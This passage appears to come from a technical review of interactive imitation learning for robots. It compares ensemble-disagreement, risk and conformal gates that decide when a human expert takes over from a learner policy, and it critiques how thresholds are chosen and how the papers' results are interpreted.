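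The experiment cannot show that one gate is safer than another, because HalfCheetah has no defined failure. Menda and colleagues treat a high joint score as a sign that the robot avoids states that might be considered failures. But an average score can hide a rare accident. Suppose that with one gate, 19 runs score 100 and one run ends with the robot on its back and a score of 0, while with another gate, all 20 runs score 95. Both gates average 95, but only the first would have damaged a real robot.

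The two-limit rule is still used on harder simulated bodies. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, trained learners with EnsembleDAgger on a four-legged ant, HalfCheetah and a humanoid, with ten random seeds for each. Ordinary networks reached average rewards of 6,305, 5,177 and 8,039. Recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations, raised the humanoid's average to 8,825. The rule can therefore train good learners for complex bodies, but Lemmel and colleagues did not compare it with other gates, so the scores don't show how much the gate contributed. Their own algorithm, which updates the learner during the run, has separate upper and lower values for both limits. The upper pair determines when the expert takes over, and the lower pair is meant to determine when she gives control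 back.

### CubeDAgger and the problem of sudden switches

EnsembleDAgger switches between the novice's and the expert's actions in a single step, which can destabilize a robot in constant motion. When the discrepancy limit triggers the switch, the command jumps by more than that limit, so a higher limit makes takeovers rarer but the jumps larger. Kobayashi designed CubeDAgger to remove these jumps. He writes the rule with square roots, so that Δ̄ limits the size of the discrepancy and σ̄ limits the standard deviation among the ensemble members. His method changes EnsembleDAgger in three ways.

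The first is the training penalty described earlier, which fits the members' actions to the limit σ̄.

The gate gives way to a weighted compromise among the actions of the expert and the K members. For each action component, the robot executes the value c that minimizes

Σₖ wₖ |aₖ − c|ᵖ

where the sum runs over all K + 1 proposals and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The exponent p depends on how the proposals are spread. If they look like a normal distribution, p is 2 and c is their weighted average. If there are outliers, p moves toward 1 and c toward the median, which ignores extreme proposals. If they are spread evenly, p grows and c approaches the midpoint between the lowest and the highest.

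A member's weight increases with its own estimated confidence, and the expert's weight increases as the members' actions move away from hers. For one action component with σ̄ = 0.1 and ten members, the expert's weight is about 2% if the members' actions are scattered around hers at a typical distance of 0.05 and each member predicts a standard deviation of 0.05. If their actions are all 1 unit away from hers and they predict standard deviations of 0.5, her weight is about 86%. The exponent is then about 1.5, and the executed action lies 2% of the way from her action to theirs, compared with 14% for a plain weighted average. Control thus passes gradually to the expert as the learner's actions get worse, and Δ̄ is no longer needed.

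Finally, CubeDAgger adds noise to the members' actions so that the robot visits more varied states. The noise drifts slowly, because noise that changes completely from step to step makes the robot shake. With steps of 0.05 seconds and a time constant of 3 seconds, 98% of the noise carries over from each step to the next.

CubeDAgger's compromise needs the expert's action at every step, so the method is a way to share control safely but does not signal when an absent expert should return.

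Kobayashi tested the changes one at a time on three simulated robots: an arm that pushes an object, a HalfCheetah that moves forward on its head, and a six-legged walker. He ran each version with 21 random seeds. The ensemble had ten output layers on top of shared hidden layers, so its members were less independent than the separate networks of Menda and colleagues. He measured the robot's reward during data collection and the finished learner's reward when random disturbances affected each action component 5% of the time.

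| Version | Reward during data collection | Reward of the finished learner under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger, Δ̄ = 1, σ̄ = 0.1 | Large drops | Better than with Δ̄ = 0.1 |
| EnsembleDAgger, Δ̄ = 0.1, σ̄ = 0.1 | Close to the expert's | Lowest |
| The stricter version with the training penalty | Close to the expert's | Clearly better than without the penalty |
| Penalty and compromise | Better than with Δ̄ = 1 | About the same as with Δ̄ = 1 |
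| Penalty, compromise and noise (CubeDAgger) | Slightly lower than without noise | Highest |

The first two rows have the same limit on disagreement and differ only in the limit on discrepancy, so comparing them helps show which limit matters more. With Δ̄ = 1, the robot often acted differently from the expert and its reward fell sharply. With Δ̄ = 0.1, the expert's actions prevailed most of the time. This goes against Menda and colleagues' expectation that the rule would be fairly insensitive to a higher τ. The members evidently often agreed on actions far from the expert's. Shared hidden layers may be part of the reason, so the result may not apply to ensembles of separate networks. It is still a reason not to rely on disagreement alone when the members share layers.

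The first version of Kobayashi's paper, from 2025, contained only these simulations. The later version adds an experiment in which a four-legged robot scoops up three balls with a net attached to its body. A person watched the robot's camera images and steered with a six-axis mouse for 30 one-minute episodes.

With EnsembleDAgger at Δ̄ = 1 and σ̄ = 0.1, the learner kept control early in the episodes and made wrong movements. The operator could regain control only by giving commands far from the learner's. If the learner's command was 0.4, for example, a correction to −0.5 would not have exceeded the limit. The operator therefore exaggerated commands, and when one took effect, the robot lurched and sometimes hit a wall. CubeDAgger with ordinary noise avoided the sudden switches, but the shaking camera image gave the operator motion sickness. Kobayashi stopped both comparisons after a single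 trial because of the strain.

The full method completed three trials. In each, the learner eventually scooped up all three balls in a test, which neither alternative ever did. The three finished learners then succeeded in 8 of 15 further tests. In most of the failures they picked up two balls and missed the last one, often because the net hid it from the camera.

This is modest evidence that the compromise is better than the two-limit rule. Each alternative had only one trial, and when that trial ended depended partly on the operator's comfort. The robot experiment also left out the stricter setting of Δ̄ = 0.1, which had kept the simulated robots close to the expert's reward and would have let the operator take control with a much smaller correction.

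## The novelty gate in ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger keeps EnsembleDAgger's disagreement score but replaces the discrepancy limit, which needs the expert's action at every step, with an estimate of how likely the learner is to fail the task. The gate can compute both without the expert. Hoque and colleagues call the disagreement score novelty and the failure estimate risk.

### The switching rule

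The learner is an ensemble of five bootstrapped networks. The gate uses one rule to call the expert and a different one to give control back:

- Call the expert if V(s) > δ_in or R(s) > β_in.
- Return control to the learner if ‖π(s) − a*(s)‖² < δ_out and R(s) < β_out.

V(s) is the disagreement score, here the variance of the ensemble members' predicted actions, averaged over the action components, and R(s) is the estimated risk. As before, π(s) is the learner's action and a*(s) is the expert's.

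A separate network estimates the risk. It predicts the probability, slightly discounted for time, that the learner will reach the goal if it takes a given action and then continues alone. R(s) is 1 minus this prediction for the learner's proposed action. The training data are the expert's steps and the learner's own, including those from regular test runs in which the learner acts without help.

The gate therefore uses disagreement to start an expert takeover but not to end it. While the expert is acting, the gate can directly measure the discrepancy between her actions and the policy's instead of inferring error from the spread of the ensemble members. This measurement also includes any error that all five members share.

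The gate checks the disagreement score again on the step after it returns control to the robot. If the average of the ensemble members' actions happens to match the expert's action while the members still differ widely, the gate returns control and then calls the expert again one step later. This should be rare for actions with several components, since all of them would have to match at once.

Unlike EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger adds steps to the imitation data only when the expert has control, so the gate also determines what the learner learns from. If the gate wrongly leaves the learner in control at some state, the learner gets no corrective example there.

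### Thresholds from a target rate

The engineer chooses a single number α, the share of steps on which a gate should trigger a takeover. The threshold δ_in is the (1 − α) quantile of the disagreement scores in all the states the learner has visited, and β_in is the same quantile of the risk estimates. With α = 0.01 and 5,000 visited states, 50 states have scores above δ_in. After each run, the algorithm recomputes both thresholds.

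This way, the engineer doesn't have to interpret a raw score, whose scale is partly arbitrary. But the threshold selects the most unusual 1% of states whether or not any of them is dangerous.

The limits for returning control are much stricter. The learner regains control only when the discrepancy is below δ_out and its estimated risk is below β_out. δ_out is the average discrepancy in the states that the expert visited, measured after training, and β_out is the median risk in the states that the learner visited. The wide gap between the median and the 99th percentile keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

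Each gate has its own allowance of α, so with α = 0.01 they can together flag up to 2% of the visited states. On the peg-threading task, Hoque and colleagues measured a switching rate of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk at this setting. They describe both as approximately within the budget, though the sum is 1.94%. Their raw totals of 84 takeovers in 5,847 steps under the learner's control give a lower rate of 1.4%. The sum could be higher because it counts a step twice when both scores exceed their limits.

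α limits how often the gate calls, and has no direct effect on how long the expert stays. In that experiment, she had control for 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps.

### States that each gate flags

Hoque and colleagues describe two early training runs on peg threading, in which a simulated arm has to pick up a ring from a random position and put it over a peg. In one run, the gripper missed the ring, and the disagreement score rose high enough to call the expert. In the other, the ring started in a position that was awkward for the still weak learner, and the risk estimate triggered the call. Their other examples of risky states are a ring wedged against the side of the peg and, on a cable-routing task, a cable close to all four obstacles.

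The missed grasp is a novel state because an expert who picks up the ring every time provides no examples of a closed gripper above a ring still on the table.

The wedged ring is at a bottleneck, where the ensemble members have plenty of similar examples and may all predict the same downward push. The risk network can still learn that pushing down does not work there, because it trains on the results of the learner's attempts. It can therefore detect mistakes that the whole ensemble shares, but only after the learner has made them.

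The risk network's estimates are only reliable near the states it has trained on. Elsewhere, Hoque and colleagues rely on the disagreement score, since a novel state triggers a call to the expert whatever the risk estimate is. If the ensemble members happen to agree in a novel state, however, the disagreement score does not trigger a call, and the risk estimate is unreliable too.

Hoque and colleagues picked these few examples to illustrate the method, and they don't count how many failures each gate caught. The gates' roles also overlap more than their labels suggest. Few of the 30 demonstrations may have covered an awkward starting position, for example, in which case the disagreement score could have flagged it as well.

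The risk network may be slow to recognize a stuck robot because of how it is trained. For a non-goal state, the training target is 0.9999 times the estimate for the next state. If the robot doesn't move, the next state is the same, so each update lowers its estimated chance of success by only about 0.01%. The estimate then depends mainly on what the network has inferred from other states. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several alarm signals on a recorded run of a different task. They found that the risk estimate did not accurately reflect the robot's progress or its local failures, and that ensemble variance often oscillated strongly and had extreme values.

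### The ablations

Hoque and colleagues trained two reduced versions of the method, one without the risk estimate and one without the novelty measure. They tested both versions on peg threading and on block stacking, where the arm has to place one cube on another and both cubes start in random positions. Each version trained for 10,000 steps. The runs with an expert on call took place after training, on peg threading only.

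| Task and gate | Takeovers in training | Expert actions in training | Training runs that succeeded | Success alone | Success with expert on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, both gates | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Peg, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 72 of 81 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Peg, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 62 of 80 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Blocks, both gates | 153 | 4,196 | 111 of 120 | 52 of 100 | – |
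| Blocks, novelty only | 109 | 841 | 47 of 79 | 31 of 100 | – |
| Blocks, risk only | 37 | 1,922 | 23 of 69 | 8 of 100 | – |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that both measures are critical to the method's performance. Both reduced versions produced clearly worse learners. On peg threading, the gap of 24 successes in 100 is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance in the test runs does not explain it. However, the steps in each row add up to a single training run, and another run of the same version could produce a better or worse learner. The table does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

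The learner's success rate without the expert measures the quality of the training data gathered with the gate. Its success rate with the expert on call is a more direct test of a takeover trigger, and the novelty gate used by itself did well on that test. Its learner finished 49% of runs alone and 90% with help. If the expert never spoils a run that the learner would have finished, the gate and the expert together rescued about 80% of the runs that would have failed. The same calculation gives about 22% for the risk gate, whose learner did equally well alone.

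The averages for successful runs imply that about 8 of the risk gate's 12 takeovers, and most of the expert's actions, happened in the 8 runs that failed. The expert took over roughly once per failed run and gave control back, but the learner still failed.

Adding the risk gate to the novelty gate raised the number of successes from 18 to 20 out of 20 runs, which is no evidence of an improvement. If two failures fell at random among the 40 runs, both would land in the novelty-only group 24% of the time. The training runs also showed no improvement on this task, where the success rate was 88% with both gates together and 89% with the novelty gate alone.

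The results were different for block stacking. With the novelty gate alone, 40% of the training runs failed even though the expert was available, compared with 8% with both gates together. Some of those failures must be misses or takeovers that ended too soon. Stacking requires a precise placement at the end of every run, which is the kind of bottleneck the risk estimate is meant to catch. The risk gate alone did worst. Its learner was hardly better than one trained by behavior cloning on 3,532 expert actions, which succeeded in 5 of 100 runs.

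### More expert data as a rival explanation

Part of the full method's advantage may come from collecting more data. For peg threading, its learner trained on 6,840 expert actions, including the 2,687 from the initial demonstrations, while the novelty-only learner trained on 3,623.

The extra actions in the full method came from longer takeovers, which lasted an average of 49 steps, compared with 11 in the novelty-only version. The number of takeovers on this task was similar, with 84 in the full method and 87 in the novelty-only version. The likely cause of the difference in length is the rule for returning control. In the full method, the expert has to wait until the risk falls below the median, but the novelty-only version does not use risk to regulate switches. Removing the risk estimate therefore changes both when the expert takes over and how long she stays in control.

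Hoque and colleagues did not test a version that called the expert based on disagreement alone but kept the full rule for giving control back, which would have separated the two effects. They also did not give the versions equal numbers of expert actions, for example by letting the novelty-only version train for longer.

The paper's other results make it unlikely that the amount of data explains everything. The risk-only version collected 2.7 times as many expert actions during training as the novelty-only version, and its learner was no better. Behavior cloning on 4,004 actions from ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 24 of 100 peg runs, half as many as the novelty-only version, which used fewer actions. On block stacking, the human-gated HG-DAgger succeeded in 56 of 100 runs with 4,535 actions, compared with 52 for the full method with 5,873. The states in which the expert acts seem to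 matter at least as much as the number of actions. In a takeover of 49 steps, many of the actions probably come from familiar states after a successful correction and add little.

The long takeovers also affect the cost to the expert. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on her as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the expected number of takeovers, I is the number of expert actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching, measured in steps. On peg threading, the training totals give 84 × (L + 49) for the full method and 87 × (L + 11) for novelty alone. If switching costs 10 steps, the full method is nearly three times as burdensome. It becomes the cheaper of the two only if switching costs more than about 1,070 steps, which is six times the maximum length of a run. It does produce the better learner in return.

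In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between calls. The full method called them 7.9 times per session of 350 steps and required 179 expert actions, both the fewest of the four methods. The study did not test either reduced version, so it does not show how much the novelty gate contributed.

### Later tests of a combined signal

Applying the alarms to completed runs is one way to remove the difference in data. Liu and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm doing kitchen tasks. An operator watched the arm and intervened whenever a state looked unsafe. The researchers then ran their alarms on the recordings and compared the flagged moments with the operator's interventions.

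Their signals differ from ThriftyDAgger's. For unfamiliarity, they measure how far predicted future camera images lie from clusters of earlier ones in a compressed representation. For failure, they train a classifier on the moments just before past interventions. The scores below are what they call overlap accuracy, in percent. The last column shows what the combination would score if the two alarms caught interventions independently of each other.

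| Task | Unfamiliarity alone | Failure alone | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1 | 87.0 | 99.4 | 98 |
| Moving an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 | 75 |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 | 77 |
| Turning off a faucet | 11.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 46 |
| Opening a double door | 42.8 | 63.3 | 78.4 | 79 |

The combination scored higher than either alarm alone on all five tasks, and the last two columns nearly match. Both results support the idea that the unfamiliarity and predicted-failure alarms catch different problems. The match also suggests that the score measures the share of the operator's interventions that the alarms caught. If so, an extra alarm can only raise the score, however many false alarms it adds, so the table cannot show whether the second signal is worth using.

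A test with a fleet of robots is less favorable to both signals. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 four-fingered robot hands, each trying to bring a cube into a target position. Ten trained programs, standing in for human supervisors, helped the hands. One rule sent supervisors to the hands with the highest disagreement scores. Another put the disagreement score and the estimated risk of failure on a common scale and added them. After training, the learner controlled all the hands for another 10,000 steps, and the supervisors only picked up dropped cubes.

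| Rule for sending supervisors during training | Successes | Dropped cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| Disagreement and risk | 4,296 | 1,398 |
| Random | 7,360 | 2,954 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. Adding the risk estimate produced 42% more successes and fewer drops, in line with the ablations. Random help produced far more successes than either rule, but its learner also dropped the cube most often. Again, the amounts of expert data may have differed, because Hoque and colleagues set the random rule to use about as much supervision as a new algorithm of their own, and the two disagreement rules may have used more or less.

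The sum also differs from ThriftyDAgger's two limits because it can give an average priority to a hand with a very high disagreement score and a low estimated risk. ThriftyDAgger would call the expert because of the disagreement score alone.

### The cable-routing test

Hoque and colleagues tested the full method on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure eight around four pegs. The learner saw only 64 × 64 color images. It started from 25 demonstrations and trained for another 1,500 steps with α = 0.01. It then succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without expert help, compared with 10 of 15 for HG-DAgger and none for behavior cloning on the initial demonstrations. When the expert could take over, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 runs.

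In those 15 runs, ThriftyDAgger's gates called the expert 6 times, for 23 actions in total. A learner that succeeds 80% of the time would finish 15 runs in a row by luck only 3.5% of the time, so the calls probably prevented some failures. But 15 successes out of 15 would be plausible even if the true rate with help were as low as 82%, and the difference between 12 and 10 successes without help is well within chance. Neither reduced version ran on the real robot, so the result is evidence for the two gates together and cannot be credited to disagreement alone.

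In one successful run, the gate triggered a takeover when the cable began to push against itself, and the expert untangled it before the learner continued. Both gates may miss the kind of failure that occurred in one of the runs without expert help. The robot stalled at the second obstacle, eventually freed itself and passed all four, but ran out of time before it reached the goal. The networks that compute the novelty and risk scores receive the current image and, for risk, the proposed action, but not the number of steps that have passed. Near the end of such a run, the image can look like one from a run that is going well.

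## Choosing the threshold and keeping it valid as the learner changes

Published thresholds for ensemble disagreement range from 0.001 on Menda and colleagues' pendulum to 1.11 in Heo and colleagues' shelf task. These two values aren't comparable because the size of a disagreement score depends on the formula, the units and number of the action components, and the random starting weights. Even in plain units, the same score can carry different levels of danger. A spread of 5 degrees among steering commands is harmless in an empty parking lot but not on a narrow bridge. A threshold therefore suits one task, one way of building the ensemble and often only one round of training.

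### Trial and error

Many engineers try several thresholds and keep one that seems to work. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) compared several gates on a simulated arm that carries a cup to a goal. They picked thresholds at which the arm requested help occasionally but not excessively in the first episodes, while conditions still matched the demonstrations. This keeps false alarms down in familiar conditions but gives little information about misses, because few things go wrong there.

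The gate's behavior can be very sensitive to the threshold. In an appendix, the preprint *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) reports tests of an EnsembleDAgger gate at thresholds from 0.03 to 0.09, averaged over three random seeds. At 0.03, the arm asked for help 70–80% of the time in the first episode, although nothing had changed yet. At 0.09, the gate did not respond when the expert later began to take the cup to a different place, and the learner kept predicting wrong actions. On a real robot, a threshold that is too low wastes the expert's time, but engineers may not discover that it is too high until the robot has an accident.

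### Percentiles of scores on the expert's data

Engineers can instead compute the disagreement score in every demonstrated state and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. At the 98th percentile, for example, 2% of the demonstrated states score above the threshold. The score's units then don't matter, because changing the formula or scale changes the scores and the threshold together.

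A percentile threshold fixes the share of steps with a high score, not the share of runs with a false alarm. If 2% of steps have high scores and these come in bursts of ten, a 200-step run contains 0.4 bursts on average, so about a third of normal runs would trigger a takeover request. Engineers who care about interruptions per run should instead set the threshold at a percentile of the highest scores from each demonstration.

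The ensemble members have also trained on the states used to set the threshold, so they probably agree more closely there than in new states of the same kind. The gate will then fire more often than the percentile was chosen to allow. Setting the threshold on held-out data avoids this, but only if engineers hold out whole demonstrations, because neighboring camera frames are nearly identical.

A percentile of scores from familiar states also does not indicate how high the score will rise in dangerous ones. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (September 2026) illustrates this with DRIL in the game CarRacing, although DRIL uses disagreement as a training reward and not for takeover. The ensemble has five Gaussian policies, and the threshold is the 98th percentile of aᵀΣa on the expert's training data. The learner earns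 +1 for each step at or below the threshold and −1 for each step above it.

The study used this reward to train a Gaussian learner and a Beta learner. The Gaussian learner draws its actions from a normal distribution, and the game clips any that fall outside the allowed range. The Beta learner draws from a distribution confined to that range. The Gaussian learner's scores sometimes crossed the threshold, but the Beta learner's often stayed below it even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. The Beta learner therefore received +1 for most steps, however it drove. A takeover gate with the same ensemble, score and threshold would often have left the Beta learner in control after the car had left the track.

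The table shows average game scores over 100 tracks for learners trained on 20 demonstrations from an expert whose actions were clipped. A score of about 900 counts as solving the game.

| Learner | After behavior cloning | Best version saved during DRIL | End of DRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| Beta | 758 | 572 | 241 |

The signal's failure to trigger takeovers is unlikely to be the only reason for the Beta learner's decline, since the Gaussian learner also ended far below its best. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline. Each row comes from a single training run. The formula may explain part of the difference in scores, because aᵀΣa grows with the size of the action and a Beta learner cannot propose an action outside the range. But a learner of another type also visits different states, which a threshold computed from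 the expert's states cannot account for.

### Learning the threshold from human interventions

HG-DAgger sets the threshold from the moments at which the human chose to take over during training. Kelly and colleagues compute this threshold, τ, in three steps:

1. At each takeover, they record the ensemble's doubt (their disagreement score) in that state.
2. They collect these values in a log over all rounds of training.
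3. They set τ to the average of the last quarter of the log.

The threshold is set from the last quarter of takeovers because these come from ensembles trained on more data, which most closely resemble the final ensemble. A smaller share would give more relevant takeovers but fewer of them.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with a car about every 30 meters in a random lane. The learner received its own position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and to the next car in each lane. It started with behavior cloning on 10,000 expert actions, then had five rounds that each added up to 2,000 more.

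Kelly and colleagues tested τ in simulation by starting the fully trained learner in states where its doubt was at most τ and in states where it was above τ.

| Starting state | Collisions | Road departures | Average duration of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt at most τ | 1 per 1,650 m | 1 per 1,650 m | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above τ | 1 per 133 m | 1 per 83 m | 3.7 s |

The learner collided about 12 times as often from the high-doubt states and left the road about 20 times as often. The two groups were supposed to be fairly similar, with headings within 15 degrees of straight and speeds of 4 to 5 meters per second. But the starting positions extended 6 meters to either side of the median on a road only 6 meters wide. If the median was the center line, some starts were off the road, which may explain part of the gap.

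Kelly and colleagues also mapped which parts of the road the threshold would mark as safe for a learner trained on a real car, and compared the maps with the space that was actually free in 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned τ was close to the best possible value on every measure they examined. In an example map, 3τ marked dangerous areas as safe, and τ/3 marked too many safe areas as dangerous. Their doubt measure combines variances, so a threefold change in τ corresponds to a change in the standard deviation of the members' actions by a factor of only about 1.7, which makes the useful range fairly narrow.

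On the real car, HG-DAgger had no collisions and no road departures in the first 5,000 samples. DAgger had one of each, and behavior cloning had one collision and six departures. Each method drove about a kilometer, with a safety driver and simulated obstacles. A learner that averages one collision per kilometer would complete a kilometer without a collision 37% of the time, so the difference from DAgger could be chance. These figures also reflect the quality of the training data, since τ did not decide when the human took over.

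τ is probably too high to use as a trigger for takeover. It is an average, so some of the logged takeovers happened at a lower doubt. If four takeovers had doubts of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30, τ would be 0.10, and a gate set at τ would have missed the first three. A low percentile of the logged doubts would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms. The human also needs a moment to react, so the recorded doubt may come from a later, more dangerous state than the one in which she should have taken over.

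Another problem is that the final training round includes the expert's actions in the states where she took over, so the finished ensemble probably agrees more closely in those states than the ensembles that produced the log did. The same τ is then more lenient for the finished learner than it was for the learners the expert supervised.

### Adjustment from expert feedback

ConformalDAgger, the gate that Zhao and colleagues propose, updates its uncertainty estimate during each run. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to build intervals that should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. The robot places an interval around each component of the learner's action, from q_lo below it to q_hi above it. Both limits follow the same update rule:

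qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γₜ/pₜ)(errₜ − α) obsₜ

Here obsₜ is 1 if the robot sees the expert's action at step t and 0 otherwise, so the limits change only when there is feedback. The value of errₜ is 1 if her action fell outside the limit and 0 otherwise. The target α is the share of her actions that may fall outside, γₜ is a step size, and pₜ is the probability of receiving feedback at that step. Dividing by pₜ compensates for the steps without feedback.

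If α is 0.1 and γₜ/pₜ is 0.05, an expert action outside the limit raises the limit by 0.045, and one inside lowers it by 0.005. The limit therefore stays level when one action in ten falls outside. The robot asks for help when the overall size of the interval exceeds a threshold τ.

The method comes with a guarantee that the long-run share of expert actions outside the intervals approaches α, however the states and the expert's behavior change. For a constant step size γ and errors no larger than B, the share after T steps differs from α by at most

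(B + γ/p) / (Tγ)

where p is the lowest probability of feedback. With B = 1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, the bound is about 0.01 after 10,000 steps, but after 100 steps it is 1.05, which excludes nothing. In the cup experiment, an attempt lasted at most 100 steps, and the robot reset the limits at the start of each episode. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful.

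The experiments ran for 15 episodes, with retraining after each one. The expert answered requests and also gave feedback on a random 20% of steps. In one condition, she changed the cup's destination at episode 5. The share of steps with expert intervention then rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. After the change, at most 40% of her actions fell outside the conformal intervals, and this share dropped to 20%. For the three-member ensemble, Zhao and colleagues used intervals of three standard deviations. All of her actions fell outside these at first, and 40% did later. The learner also adapted to the new destination faster with ConformalDAgger.

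Disagreement is a poor signal for this kind of change because the states are familiar and all the ensemble members have learned the old destination, so they agree on an action that is now wrong. Only feedback from the expert can reveal that she wants something else. The two methods performed about equally well when nothing changed and when the arm's starting position changed, which is closer to the problem disagreement is meant to detect.

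The size of ConformalDAgger's interval depends only on the learner's past errors, not on its current state, so the method detects recent errors but does not predict upcoming ones. If an unfamiliar object appears in front of the robot, the interval stays the same until the expert has given feedback in that situation, whereas an ensemble could disagree immediately.

Engineers still have to choose τ by hand. In the preprint's tests, ConformalDAgger worked with values from 0.03 to 0.15, a wider range than EnsembleDAgger did, but at 0.18 and above it could fail to ask for help and had to wait for the human to intervene. Frequent feedback could also shrink the intervals too far. When the expert's goal did not change and she gave feedback on 50% or 90% of steps, the intervals missed more of her actions than intended.

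Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm that wipes a line off a whiteboard. When the expert switched from a straight stroke to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger triggered more expert help than the EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger gates, and its retrained learner produced a clearer zigzag. The "ensemble" was three samples from a single diffusion policy. Differences among such samples mostly reflect how varied the demonstrations were, so the comparison is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained policies.

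*ASkDAgger* (2025) adjusts the threshold to reach a chosen specificity, the share of cases needing no help in which the robot does not request it. The gate's own specificity is TN/(TN + FP), where TN counts the cases in which it correctly does not trigger and FP counts its false alarms. When the gate does not trigger, the robot still requests help at random with probability p, so the overall specificity is (1 − p) times the gate's. With p = 0.05 and a target of 0.90, the gate needs a specificity of about 0.947. This method controls false alarms directly but does not limit misses.

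### What retraining does to the threshold

Engineers retrain the ensemble members after each round of data collection, and the members' scores change even in states that nobody has demonstrated. The earlier straight-line example shows this. The expert's actions vary around a line with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all her demonstrations lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The table compares a fixed threshold of 0.01, the variance of her actions around the line, with the 99th percentile of scores in states spread evenly over that interval.

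| Demonstrations | With a fixed threshold of 0.01, the learner acts up to | 99th-percentile threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x = 1.5 | 0.0031 |
| 110 | x = 3.5 | 0.00035 |
| 1,100 | x = 10.1 | 0.000036 |

As demonstrations accumulate, the fixed threshold lets the learner act further from the data, even though no demonstration goes beyond x = 1. If the expert turns sharply at x = 2, the gate would hand her control in time after 11 demonstrations but not after 110. A fixed threshold is therefore the wrong choice when new data keep coming from the same states, as they do when experts add ordinary demonstrations.

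The percentile threshold shrinks along with the scores, so the gate still calls the expert at x = 2. But it also calls her in 1% of the familiar states, near x = 0 and x = 1, however much the learner has improved. After 1,100 demonstrations, the members' predictions there have a standard deviation of about 0.006, roughly a sixteenth of the expert's own variation, so her help would make no practical difference. A threshold set at a quantile of recent scores, as in ThriftyDAgger, is the wrong choice when the learner has mastered the task and the expert's time is scarce.

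A threshold set at a percentile of recent scores can also trigger too few expert calls. Suppose a gate uses the 99th percentile of the last 10,000 scores, and the robot moves to a new kitchen where every score is higher than any before. Once 1,000 of the 10,000 scores come from the new kitchen, they have raised the threshold so much that only 100 of them exceed it, and the gate doesn't call the expert in the other 90% of these novel states. A fixed threshold would keep triggering calls until retraining lowered the scores.

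After each retraining, engineers could avoid this last problem by recomputing the percentile on held-out expert demonstrations instead of the robot's recent states. They could also ignore any spread below a minimum, such as the expert's own variation. In the line example, however, that minimum is 0.01, and the gate would again let the learner act far beyond the data. No threshold removes this conflict, because the members agree equally closely at x = 3 whether they are right or wrong.

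Cai and colleagues criticize fixed thresholds for not adapting as the learner improves. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, extend the criticism to uncertainty gates in general, arguing that each gate is tied to one version of the policy and must be recalibrated or retrained whenever the policy changes. In simulation, they collected 50 extra runs after each round to recalibrate or retrain three gates that use other signals. On a real robot, they could collect only 20 runs per version and found calibration highly unstable, so they left these gates out of that experiment.

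Twenty runs may be too few to set the threshold. On one of the paper's robot tasks, putting a marker into a cup, the initial learner succeeded only 20% of the time, so 20 runs would contain about four successes. If the threshold were the highest score in those four successful runs, a new successful run would exceed it and cause a false alarm 20% of the time on average. In one calibration out of 16, the false alarm rate would be above 50%.

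Li and colleagues also found that ThriftyDAgger often called the expert during successful runs on the real robot, especially in early rounds. This is consistent with a gate that flags the same share of states however well the learner is doing, although ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate may have caused some of the calls. These false alarms took up a lot of the expert's time, because the expert kept control for the rest of the run.

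Another option is a boundary that does not depend on the learner, so retraining does not move it. Before the learner's training starts, *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's runs to compute a region for each moment of the task that should contain the expert's states. The expert takes over when the robot is too far from the center of the current region, for example at 70% of its radius, and returns control when the robot is close again, for example at 20%. In simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting, its results depended less on the choice of thresholds than did those of LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with separate limits for taking and returning control.

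TubeDAgger needs to know how far into the task the robot is, so it could compare a robot that is merely slow with the wrong region. If the regions are too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method reduces to behavior cloning, and if they are too wide, learning stops early with a poor policy.

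## Demonstrations that show more than one right action

A threshold on disagreement only makes sense if ensemble members disagree because they lack data. But experts often act differently in the same state across demonstrations. Depending on the kind of policy, this can make members disagree where any of their actions would work, or agree on an action that appears in none of the demonstrations.

### Two ways around an obstacle

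Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of its lane. In 50 demonstrations the expert steers −1 (left) and in another 50 she steers +1 (right). Both are correct, and the state is as familiar as any in the data. If a member trained on squared error outputs the steering command a here, its average loss is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

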